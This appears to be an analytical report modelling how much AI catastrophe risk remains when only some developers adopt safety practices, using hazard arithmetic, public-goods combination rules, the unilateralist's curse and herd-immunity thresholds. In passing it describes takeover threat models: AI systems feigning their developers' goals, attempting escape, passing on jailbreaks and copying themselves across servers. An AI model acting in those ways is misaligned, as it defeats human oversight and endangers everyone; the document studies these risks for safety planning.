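# Modelling risk reduction from partial adoption of safety practices during a critical period

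## The question and the basic quantities

When only some developers of advanced AI adopt a safety practice, part of the risk of a catastrophe remains. A fairly simple model can estimate how much remains, given some idea of how dangerous each developer is and how much of that danger the practice removes. The practice could be slower development, outside evaluators with an employee's access to the company, or anything else that makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

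The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it improves its models. The standard worry is that a rival will press ahead. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought the United States must not lose its lead over China. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) see the same problem among companies, and write in *Who Can Say No?* that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Whether such a pause would make the world safer is partly a matter of arithmetic, which requires a few definitions.

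### Hazard and probability

The *hazard* at a given moment is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens then, given that it has not happened already. The economist Li Gan (2026) applies this measure to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, much as economists already apply it to environmental catastrophes. The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the hazard added up over a period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12.

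To get from H to a probability, cut the period into short steps. The chance of coming through one step unharmed is one minus the hazard in that step. The chance of coming through all of them is the product of those numbers, and as the steps shrink the product approaches exp(-H). The probability of catastrophe is the remainder:

P = 1 - exp(-H)

For H = 0.12, this is about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in June, for example, no longer applies if a catastrophe happened in March.

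H is useful because hazards can be added across years, unlike probabilities. Two successive years that each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe carry a 75 percent chance together. Each year has a hazard of 0.693, and the total of 1.386 corresponds to that 75 percent. Hazards from separate developers also add if their dangers arise independently. The same proportional cut in hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by different amounts depending on the starting risk. Halving H lowers a 75 percent risk to 50 percent, and a 25 percent risk to about 13 percent.

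### Danger from having a model and danger from building the next one

Gan also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates with each month of use, because the model has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model, which may behave in ways that nobody has had the chance to study. It accumulates with each unit of capability gained, regardless of how fast the developer gains it.

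If a developer takes 36 months to make progress that would otherwise take 18, the step hazard stays the same because the developer makes the same progress, but the state hazard roughly doubles. Slowing down by itself therefore increases the risk, and the case for it depends on what people do with the extra months. Amodei argues that an additional year or two would help because researchers would use it to advance alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard for every later AI model. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that if this research yields nothing, a slower pace only adds exposure.

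How much risk a practice removes also depends on whether it acts on state hazard or step hazard. Monitoring a model already in use acts mainly on state hazard, while tests that a developer must pass before a larger training run act mainly on step hazard. Gan's companion paper assumes that the two contribute equally at full speed. On that assumption, a practice that removed 90 percent of state hazard and none of the step hazard would remove only 45 percent of the total.

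These quantities need a start and an end date. The *critical period* is the time when most of the catastrophic risk in question falls. For AI, it is usually taken to run from systems that can automate AI research to systems that far outperform human experts in nearly every field. Counting hazard only within this period means assuming that the danger largely stops when it ends. Gan states this assumption openly and suggests it might hold because very capable AI that people still control could help align its successors. Anyone who doubts the assumption would need to add the hazard of later years to H.

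### Efficacy and coverage

An *adopter* is a developer that has the practice in force at a given time. A developer that has signed a pledge but not yet carried it out does not count. *Efficacy*, written e, is the fraction of an adopter's hazard that the practice removes. If efficacy is 90 percent, the practice lowers a developer's hazard from 2 percent a month to 0.2 percent a month.

Efficacy is the fraction by which a practice reduces hazard. At high levels of risk, this differs noticeably from the fraction by which it reduces the probability of catastrophe. If every developer adopted a practice with 90 percent efficacy, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 would fall to 0.139, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 13 percent, a relative drop of roughly 83 percent. If the probability started at 25 percent, the same practice would reduce it to 2.8 percent, a relative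 drop of about 89 percent.

When companies carry unequal danger, adoption should be measured by the adopters' share of the total hazard rather than by their number. Suppose one of three developers accounts for 80 percent of the hazard because its systems are far ahead, the other two account for 10 percent each, and a safety practice removes 90 percent of the hazard from any developer that adopts it. If the two smaller developers adopt, the practice covers two thirds of the companies but only 20 percent of the hazard, and it removes 18 percent of the total. If only the large developer adopts, the practice removes 72 percent.

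The right measure is *coverage*, the share of unprotected hazard that comes from adopters, which is 20 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. Unprotected hazard is the hazard each developer would create if nobody had the practice. If one of three equal developers adopts a practice with 90 percent efficacy, it then accounts for less than 5 percent of the remaining hazard. Coverage is therefore based on hazard without the practice, since a measure taken after adoption would make an effective practice look trivial.

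Coverage is harder to observe than a list of signatories. A company's hazard cannot be measured directly, so any estimate depends on judgements about how capable its systems are and how it uses them. A company's share of the total hazard can also change within a year if it falls behind or pulls ahead.

### The AI Futures Project's worked example

The most useful source of numbers for the model is *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four options for American regulation. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published it in 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

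The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company keeps for internal use. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for serving customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap and notes that companies might stockpile training data during it.

Two other options slow research down without stopping it, and the group would pick one of them. Under compute floors, a company must devote a minimum share of its computing power to outside customers (70 percent in the example) and another to safety research whose results it publishes (25 percent). Because of the publishing requirement, the regulator does not have to distinguish safety research from ordinary research, since a company that did ordinary research on that compute would give the benefits to its competitors. Under a lag, companies may use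 only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to help with AI research. This would delay the point at which an AI is able to sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

The fourth option caps risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk it runs, and the government would keep that risk below a limit. The group thinks this is the best regime in principle, because a company could go faster whenever it had a strong safety case (a reasoned argument that its systems are safe enough). But the regime is also the most vulnerable to poor judgement, pressure from companies and political abuse.

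Each option would bind every American frontier developer, so it is a *common rule* rather than one company's own restraint. Because it would not bind Chinese developers, adoption would be complete in the United States but partial worldwide.

The worked example belongs to the fourth option. Its critical period runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Group members' median forecasts for the start of this period range from 2027 to 2030. At full speed, the period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The safety-case regime lowers this chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says this means an average of roughly 1 percent a month with three frontier companies.

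That last figure matches a simple calculation. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to H = 0.511, and dividing this by 18 months and three companies gives 0.95 percent per company per month. The match suggests that the group kept the period at its full-speed length, although the regime is supposed to slow development. If development took 30 months, the same 40 percent would allow each company only about 0.57 percent a month. The group concedes that even 1 percent is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight-hour.

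### The running example

The figures from here on follow the structure of that scenario, with three developers of equal hazard and a critical period of 18 months. Because the hazards are equal, coverage is the same as the share of companies that adopt the practice, and each adopter adds one third. The assumed efficacy of the practice is 90 percent. This is generous, since the fall from 75 to 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example is a 63 percent cut in cumulative hazard. A high value is useful because adopters then contribute little risk, which makes it clear that most of what remains comes from the developers that did not adopt.

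The unprotected risk takes two values, 75 percent and 25 percent, both of which are judgements. The AI Futures Project calls itself highly uncertain and offers its numbers "for the sake of example". Gan, who builds on them, describes the result as a scenario and not an estimate. Gan's paper on racing also collects figures from others. Greenblatt, in 2025, also put the risk at 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

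These people were not answering the same question. Some of the figures cover a century and some a decade, and a takeover need not mean extinction. The 75 percent also supposes that a full-speed takeoff happens, whereas an estimate for the whole century includes the chance that it never does. Gan therefore treats 25 percent as a cautious lower case for a risk that is conditional on takeoff. A reader who trusts the surveys will want to go lower still, and the conversion is simple:

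| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard H | Average hazard per month, over 18 months | Average per developer, three equal developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (running example, high) | 1.386 | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 40% (AI Futures Project, safety-case regime) | 0.511 | 2.8% | 0.95% |
| 25% (running example, low) | 0.288 | 1.6% | 0.53% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.28% | 0.09% |

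The monthly averages only give a sense of scale, since the danger is unlikely to be spread evenly over the period. Near the bottom of the table, H and P are almost equal, so cutting the hazard by some fraction cuts the probability by nearly the same fraction. At 75 percent the relationship is far from linear, and removing a third of the hazard removes less than a third of the risk. Running both values shows which results hold in both cases. Neither value is a forecast of what will happen to three actual companies.

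## How risk from several developers adds up

To estimate how much one company's adoption reduces risk, a model needs a rule for combining the risks from all developers. The simplest rule is to add them, but others are plausible. In the running example, where the unprotected risk is 75 percent, adoption by a single company could leave the risk at 75, 62 or 13 percent, depending on the rule.

### Adding the hazards

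Write h_i for developer i's unprotected cumulative hazard over the critical period, and let a_i be 1 if that developer adopts the practice and 0 if it does not. The total is

H = Σ h_i (1 - e a_i)

where the sum runs over all developers. The formula assumes that any developer could cause the catastrophe on its own, and that the danger at one company does not depend on events at the others. Gan also adds hazards across companies, and assumes that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. On that assumption, a careful company loses as much from a rival's failure as from its own.

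In the high case of the running example, each developer starts with a third of 1.386, or 0.462, and adoption cuts this to 0.046. With one adopter the total is 0.970, which converts to a 62.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The other results follow in the same way (the reductions come from unrounded figures):

| Adopters | Risk left, starting from 75% | Reduction from the latest adopter | Risk left, starting from 25% | Reduction from the latest adopter |
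|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | | 25% | |
| 1 | 62.1% | 12.9 points | 18.2% | 6.8 points |
| 2 | 42.6% | 19.5 points | 10.9% | 7.4 points |
| 3 | 12.9% | 29.6 points | 2.8% | 8.0 points |

In the high case, every adopter removes 0.416 of hazard, but the third lowers the risk by more than twice as much as the first. The difference comes entirely from converting hazard to probability. Removing 0.416 of hazard multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe, exp(-H), by 1.52, so the first adopter raises that chance from 25 to about 38 percent, and the third raises it from 57 to 87 percent. The first adopter lowers the risk less because two other companies remain dangerous, and in many of the cases where it avoids causing a catastrophe, one of them causes one anyway.

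In the low case, the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 75 percent, and each adopter multiplies it by only 1.09. Each of the three adopters therefore reduces the risk by almost the same amount.

Early adoption contributes as much to the final result as later adoption, because the companies are identical and the order in which they adopt doesn't affect the final risk. If the first adopter abandoned the practice after the other two had joined, the risk would rise from 12.9 to 42.6 percent. The value of one company's adoption depends on what the others do, so a company that expects the rest to follow has more reason to adopt than the 12.9-point reduction from the first adoption suggests.

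Gan divides the hazard by the number of companies, so a fourth company moving at the same pace as the other three would leave the total hazard unchanged. This helps isolate the effect of competition, but Gan does not offer it as an estimate of how an extra company changes the actual danger. If each company without the practice instead has a hazard of 0.462, adding a fourth such company raises the risk from 75 to 84 percent when the original three have not adopted the practice, and from 12.9 to 45 percent when they have. The truth could lie between these two assumptions, for instance if the newcomer hires researchers and buys chips that the existing companies would otherwise have used.

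### When one developer decides the outcome

Economists have studied similar rules for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the *weakest-link* rule as X = min x_i, where x_i is what person i contributes and X is what the community gets. Everyone therefore receives only as much as the smallest contributor provides. The *best-shot* rule replaces the minimum with the maximum.

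In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies both rules, and a third in which efforts add up, to the chance that a computer system works. He illustrates all three with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, the lowest point decides whether the defence succeeds. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

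For a practice that each developer either adopts or does not, with H₀ as the total unprotected hazard, the two rules become:

Weakest link: H = H₀ (1 - e min a_i)

Best shot: H = H₀ (1 - e max a_i)

A fourth possibility is that all the danger arises at the frontier. In that case H = H₀ (1 - e a_L), where a_L is 1 if the leader adopts. For the high case of the running example, the four rules give:

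| Rule | One adopter | Two adopters | Three adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.1% | 42.6% | 12.9% |
| Weakest link | 75% | 75% | 12.9% |
| Best shot | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Leader only | 12.9% if the leader adopts, otherwise 75% | 12.9% if the leader adopts, otherwise 75% | 12.9% |

The right rule depends partly on the practice. If a company monitors its own models more closely, that doesn't reduce the risk from anyone else's models, so adding hazards is a natural starting point. If the company instead uses its models to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software, it also protects people from its rivals' models, and the best-shot rule fits better. A company might do both, in which case no single rule would cover everything it does.

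The additive rule also differs from Varian's version, in which one person can make up for another by working harder. A developer cannot do this by being more careful with its own models, because it cannot remove more than its own hazard. Even a perfect practice at one of the three companies would leave the risk at 60 percent, barely below the 62 percent left by a practice that is 90 percent effective.

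The additive rule produces almost the same pattern as the weakest-link rule when each developer is dangerous enough. Suppose each of three developers, if unprotected, would by itself carry a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. If two of them adopted the practice, the risk would still be above 99 percent. Universal adoption would bring it down only to 75 percent, because the remaining tenth of each developer's hazard is still large. If the danger is this high, making catastrophe unlikely requires both universal adoption and a practice that is far more than 90 percent effective.

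Adding developers can raise or lower reliability, depending on how their efforts combine. Varian supposes that people value reliability equally but face different costs of effort. When efforts add up, the person with the lowest cost does all the work, so reliability tends to rise with group size because a larger group is likely to include someone with a very low cost. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on the person with the highest cost, so it falls as the group grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The most careless of the 72 would decide the outcome under a strict weakest-link rule, whereas under the additive rule most of them would matter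 little unless they could build something dangerous.

A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives some support to the leader-only rule. As described in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), it compares the capability frontier with a *safety range*, the range of capability that developers can handle safely. Safety research extends the range, and general AI research moves the frontier. Once the frontier crosses the edge of the range, further development is unsafe unless developers hold back. This implies that a follower whose models are still well inside the range adds little danger, even if it is not especially careful. The protection is temporary, since the follower may cross the same edge later. A follower that ignores safety research may also have a narrower range than the leader.

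### Developers with unequal hazards

When developers contribute unequally to the hazard, the share of it that adopters account for matters more than the number of adopters. Suppose the leader accounts for 70 percent of the unprotected hazard and two followers for 15 percent each, with the total risk still at 75 percent. Under the additive rule, if only the leader adopts, 37 percent of the hazard remains (30 percent from the followers and 7 percent from the leader), and the risk is 40.1 percent. If only the followers adopt, 73 percent of the hazard remains and the risk is 63.7 percent. The two followers together reduce the risk by about a third as much as the leader does alone.

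The same comparison holds when the risk starts at 25 percent. The risk falls to 10.1 percent if the leader adopts the practices and to 18.9 percent if both followers do.

As with equal developers, the size of each reduction depends on who has already adopted. In the high case, the leader's adoption lowers the risk by about 35 points if it goes first and about 51 if it joins after both followers. A campaign that has signed up every company except the leader may therefore look nearly complete when the most valuable step still remains.

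A company with somewhat weaker models and poor security could be more dangerous than a careful company with the most capable models. It would then be better to start by persuading the less capable company to adopt safety practices.

The additive and weakest-link rules differ most when the last non-adopter is small. If the leader and one follower adopt, the remaining risk is 27.8 percent under the additive rule and 75 percent under the weakest-link rule. A government deciding whether to delay an agreement until the last small developer signs would need to know which rule is more accurate.

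### The unilateralist's curse

The weakest-link view draws some of its support from a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each of n people has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them acts is

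P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

In one example, the true value of the step is -1, and the errors in people's estimates of it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to 40 percent with three people and almost exactly 50 percent with four.

The outcome in this model depends on whoever makes the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. This causes trouble even though nobody in the model is selfish or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one person with Austin's opinion for the rabbits to overrun large areas of farmland.

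Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to AI and conclude that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. Caution by the others can still help, because nobody knows beforehand who will misjudge a particular step. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that people who know about the curse should require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, and that this threshold should rise with the size of the group. When the true values and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

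Suppose some of the three people in the earlier example are cautious and use a bar of 1. Each cautious person then acts by mistake only 2.3 percent of the time. One cautious person lowers the chance that somebody acts from 40 to 31 percent, two lower it to 20 percent, and three lower it to 7 percent. This is the additive pattern again, since each cautious person lowers the chance by more than the one before. The formula is another form of the additive rule, because a probability p corresponds to a hazard of -ln(1 - p), and n equal hazards add up.

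A company can also misjudge a step without causing a catastrophe. For example, it might release a model that it should have held back, and the model might still do no great harm. Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires both the chance that a company makes the mistake and the chance that the mistake leads to catastrophe.

The curse works in reverse when any one person can block something useful, as a single permanent member can in the United Nations Security Council. Suppose three companies are considering a worthwhile safety agreement that takes effect only if all of them sign, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The agreement then fails about 40 percent of the time. Letting willing companies start without the others avoids this problem, though the agreement may face the thresholds in adoption decisions covered in the next section.

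### When failures are not independent

Adding hazards and multiplying chances both assume that failures at different developers are independent. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) questions whether failures are independent across the many AI systems that a single developer runs. It calls 1 - (1 - p)^n a naive model of the risk from n such systems, partly because developers respond when an AI system tries to cause a catastrophe and fails. If a company shuts down all its systems after catching one attempt, the risk is the chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one.

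If every attempt has the same chances, the probability that one succeeds before any is caught is at most P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)], however many attempts there are. Suppose an attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, the company catches it 20 percent of the time, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is then at most 20 percent. If nobody reacted to caught attempts, twenty independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. Clymer and colleagues add that the attempts are not fully independent, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards and do better next time.

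The same reasoning can extend to several companies, but more weakly. A company that catches its own model trying to escape has a strong reason to investigate. Its rivals can react only if they hear about the attempt, believe that their own models might do the same, and are willing to act. If they do react, the additive rule overstates the total risk, because one company's near miss lowers the hazard at the others.

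Failures can also have shared causes. Clymer and colleagues discuss several ways in which a large group of AI systems might misbehave together. The systems might all be pretending to share their developers' goals, for example, or one might pass on a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Something similar could happen across companies if they train their models by similar methods and rely on the same safety techniques. For two dependent failures A and B, Clymer and colleagues give the general rule

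P(A or B) = 1 - [1 - P(A | not B)] [1 - P(B)]

where P(A | not B) is the chance of A given that B does not happen. When the two share causes, the absence of B makes A less likely too, so the combined risk is lower than it would be for independent failures. In the running example, each unprotected developer has a 37 percent chance of causing catastrophe by itself. With independent failures, the chance that at least one does so is 75 percent. If all three would fail in exactly the same circumstances, it is only 37 percent.

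Shared causes also make partial adoption less useful. If all three companies would fail in the same circumstances, the additive rule becomes the weakest-link rule, because a non-adopter still causes any disaster that an adopter avoids. The risk stays at 37 percent with one or two adopters and falls to about 4.5 percent only when the third company adopts the practices.

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has much the same effect, because the difficulty would be the same for every company. A 75 percent risk might mean that the cumulative hazard is known to be 1.386. It might also mean a 75 percent chance that alignment is very hard, in which case catastrophe is almost certain without protection, and a 25 percent chance that there is no danger. Suppose the cumulative hazard is 6 if alignment is hard and zero otherwise. The risk is then 74 percent with one adopter, 68 percent with two and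 34 percent with three. These risks are all higher than the additive results, although the starting risk is almost identical. People who agree on the overall risk can therefore disagree sharply about the value of partial adoption.

### Two views of partial adoption

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the weakest-link view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, goals compatible with human survival, and that one such system would be enough to defeat everyone else. If both claims are right, a careful company that builds superintelligence is about as dangerous as a careless one, and restraint by some companies only changes who builds it.

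In the model's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the hazard of building superintelligence is enormous and that the efficacy of existing safety practices is close to zero. If they are right, even universal adoption of those practices would achieve little. A practice that stopped anyone from building superintelligence would help, but it would have to cover everyone who could build it. Their position is therefore an argument against relying on partial adoption during the final step to superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against partial measures that reduce the danger from less capable systems, because people might still be able to contain those systems.

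Rendall and colleagues share part of this view. They compare human control over a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, and think people could stop it only before it reached that level. But they do not think catastrophe is inevitable, and they think joint safety research would help because it would make the first developer of superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Research that reaches non-adopters lowers their hazard too, and the additive formula leaves this out.

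Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, is more hopeful about partial adoption. He thinks safety measures can lower the risk without being perfect or universal, and that careful developers near the frontier can help protect everyone else. His view combines the additive rule with part of the best-shot rule, because adopters make their own models safer and also use them to strengthen defences against other people's models.

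A small change to the formula shows how much the second part could matter. Suppose the first adopter's defensive work removes 30 percent (a purely illustrative figure) of the hazard from every non-adopter. In the high case, one adopter then leaves a risk of 50 percent instead of 62, and two leave 34 percent instead of 43. The first adopter lowers the risk by 25 points and the second by 16, so the first is no longer the least valuable. If defences work even moderately well, there is a strong case for having at least one careful developer at the frontier.

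Whether defences would work that well is an open question. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers recommend developing kinds of AI that favour defenders, and add that more research is needed on how far this is possible. They also report a concern that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping people invent new biological weapons. Repairing software before a rival's model can exploit it is probably easier than protecting a whole population from a new pathogen. The 30 percent figure would therefore vary greatly between kinds of catastrophe.

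A company or country strong enough to defend everyone might also be strong enough to dominate them, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Staying at the frontier to provide this defence may lead rivals to speed up, an effect the additive formula leaves out because it holds each company's behaviour fixed.

### Evidence that would favour one rule over another

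Researchers could investigate some of this disagreement by giving models from different companies the same safety tests and checking whether the models fail in the same situations. If they mostly do, the failures probably share causes, and partial adoption reduces risk less than the additive rule implies. If models from different companies fail in different situations, adding hazards is a better approximation.

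Researchers could test defensive use by having a weaker model attack systems that a stronger model has had time to protect, then varying the gap between the two models. If the defence works with a lead of a few months, that would support Karnofsky's view. If the attacker usually wins even against a much stronger defender, one careful company cannot do much for the others. Results from software would be weak evidence about biology, so each kind of attack would need its own tests.

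Records of serious incidents could help test the leader-only rule. If the worst incidents occur when a company first reaches a new level of capability, and followers later reach the same level without trouble, then most of the hazard is at the frontier. The rule leaves out a large part of the danger if followers keep having accidents with models that the leader has already run safely. The records would also show whether companies change their precautions after a near miss elsewhere, but only if companies report near misses.

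The claim that any single builder of superintelligence would be enough to cause catastrophe is the hardest to check, because the decisive test would be the catastrophe. Indirect evidence would have to come from how well safety methods keep working as models improve. It could come from the testbeds that Clymer and colleagues describe, in which an auditor trains models with known behaviour and then tests whether people can predict it. Predictions that became steadily worse as the models grew more capable would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Accurate predictions would count against them only weakly, since they expect the failure at a level of capability that no testbed has reached.

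## When the effect of adoption has a threshold

Under the additive rule, each adopter removes the same amount of hazard however many others have adopted. Some dangers and some adoption decisions have thresholds instead. If harm spreads from one AI system to the next, the spread may die out only when enough systems are protected. Companies may also find a practice worthwhile only after enough rivals have adopted it, in which case adoption tends either to stall near zero or to spread to every company.

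### Harm that spreads from system to system

Infectious disease is the best-studied example of harm that spreads. Its central quantity is the *basic reproduction number*, R0, which *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) defines as the average number of people each infectious person infects when everyone is susceptible. An outbreak shrinks if R0 is below 1 and grows if R0 is above 1, unless it dies out by chance in its first few generations.

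To apply this to AI, let c be coverage, measured here as the share of systems that adopters run, and let e be the efficacy of their protection. Each affected system would pass the harm to R0 others, but a share ec of those others resist it. Each case therefore causes

R = R0 (1 - e c)

further cases. The spread dies out when R is below 1, which requires

c > (1 - 1/R0) / e

For a perfect vaccine this becomes 1 - 1/R0. Vegvari and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where an R0 of about 3 means 67 percent of people need immunity. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the same quantity by efficacy to allow for an imperfect vaccine. With the 90 percent efficacy of the running example, the required coverage is 74 percent for an R0 of 3, 89 percent for an R0 of 5, and 100 percent for an R0 of 10. Above 10, even full coverage is not enough.

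Measles comes close to this ceiling. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* assumes a vaccine that is 95 percent effective and finds that the coverage needed rises from 88 percent at an R0 of 6 to more than 99 percent at an R0 of 19. Above an R0 of 20, the only remedies would be a better vaccine or fewer contacts between people. The equivalent for AI would be stronger protection for each system or fewer connections between systems.

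Falling short of the threshold is less of a failure than the formula suggests. Vegvari and colleagues also give an equation for the share of people, P, whom an uncontrolled epidemic eventually infects: P = 1 - exp(-R0 P). Suppose three developers each run a third of a large number of systems, R0 is 3, and the practice fully protects nine in ten of an adopter's systems while doing nothing for the tenth. Applying the equation to the systems without working protection gives:

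| Adopters | Further cases per case | Share of all systems eventually affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.3 | Close to zero |

With two adopters, coverage is 67 percent, below the 74 percent threshold, but the outbreak still shrinks from 94 to 13 percent of systems. Whether that is enough depends on how many systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. If it takes only a few hundred, an outbreak that reaches 13 percent of a million systems is about as bad as one that reaches them all.

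The formula assumes that each case is equally likely to reach any other system. But people mix mostly with their households, colleagues and friends, and AI agents at one company may exchange far more messages with each other than with outsiders. Vegvari and colleagues cite a simple model in which differences in age and social contact lower the COVID-19 threshold to 43 percent, because the infection reaches the best-connected people early and leaves them immune. A vaccination campaign gets this benefit only if it vaccinates those people. In simulations with a 90 percent effective vaccine and an R0 of 2, *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* puts the threshold at 48 percent for a strategy that targets households, 61 percent for random vaccination and 89 percent for vaccinating the eldest first. For AI, this favours starting with the systems that exchange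 the most data with others, even if their developer isn't the largest.

The formula suits harms that spread from one system to the next through many similar systems. A message that gets one AI agent to ignore its safeguards might also get the agent to send the message on. A model that has escaped its developer's control might copy itself by breaking into one server after another. Protecting each system would then help everyone further along the chain. Any value of R0 for these harms would be a guess at present, but software can copy itself so fast that a value above 10 is easy to imagine.

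Other harms involve no such chain. If a single model could seize power by itself, high coverage elsewhere would not stop it. The theft of one company's model weights is harmful even if it never leads to another theft. A pathogen designed with an AI model would spread from person to person, but developers' precautions would affect only the chance that someone makes it. Once it was spreading, its R0 would depend on its biology and on how people behave. For all these harms, the previous section's rules for combining hazards are a better guide than a critical level of coverage.

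### Why a company might wait for the others

The second source of thresholds is the decision to adopt. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, ask when a firm will pay for protection if another firm's carelessness can still harm it. Their main example is airline baggage. When they wrote, airlines could screen the bags their own passengers checked in, but almost none screened bags arriving from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta to the Pan Am plane by way of Frankfurt.

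Let p be the chance that an unprotected firm suffers a loss L through its own failure, and let q be the chance that it suffers the same loss through any one unprotected neighbour. With k such neighbours, the chance of escaping harm from all of them is (1 - q)^k. Protection removes the firm's own risk completely in this model, but it makes a difference only if the firm would have failed without it and nobody else would have caused the loss anyway. The firm therefore adopts if

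cost < pL (1 - q)^k

Kunreuther and Heal use this form for computer networks, where one infected machine can harm all the others. In a very large network where nobody else has protection, protecting one machine is worth almost nothing to its owner. Airlines are different because a bomb can destroy only one plane, so each careless airline becomes less dangerous to any one rival as the number of airlines grows. An AI catastrophe that harms everyone is more like the network case than the airline case.

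Suppose there are five firms, with p = 0.2, L = 100 and q = 0.2, and protection costs 12. A firm with four unprotected neighbours would pay at most 8.2 for it, so none adopts alone. If one firm commits, the most each of the others would pay rises to 10.2, which is still too low. If two commit, it rises to 12.8, and the other three adopt too. Once all five are protected, protection is worth 20 to each firm, so the first two have no reason to regret adopting it.

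Full adoption would leave each firm 55 better off, because each expects to lose 67 when no firm is protected but pays only 12, and loses nothing, when all are. Yet the first firm to commit is 3.8 worse off until others follow, and the second is 1.8 worse off. A government could overcome this by fining unprotected firms slightly more than 3.8, which would make protection worthwhile even for a firm acting alone. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if the fine works, no firm has to pay it, whereas a government would have to pay out a subsidy to get the same result.

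If protection cost 30, no number of early adopters would be enough. A firm would refuse to pay even if all its neighbours had protection, because its own risk costs it only 20. All five would still be better off paying 30 each than losing 67 each. Every firm does better by holding out whatever the others do, so the firms need a binding rule to escape this prisoner's dilemma.

The running example gives similar results if every developer loses the same amount when a catastrophe happens at any one of them. In the high case, successive adopters lower the risk by 12.9, 19.5 and 29.6 points. If the practice costs a developer 15 percent of what it would lose in a catastrophe, no developer wants to adopt first, but one committed developer leads both of the others to adopt. In the low case, the reductions run only from 6.8 to 8.0 points. Early adopters can then persuade the rest only if the cost falls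 within that narrow range, because everyone adopts anyway if the cost is lower and nobody does if it is higher. The argument that other companies will follow one company's example is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is high.

The value of L also depends on whose losses count. A company that considers only its shareholders will set L much lower than a government that considers the whole population. For society, a practice can therefore be well worth its cost even in the range where no company would choose it.

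### Tipping sets

Kunreuther and Heal find that when firms are identical, either all of them adopt or none do. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) allow firms to differ and ask which of them could change the outcome. A group of firms is a *critical coalition* if its adoption leads all the others to adopt. The coalition is minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough. Any two of the five firms above form such a coalition.

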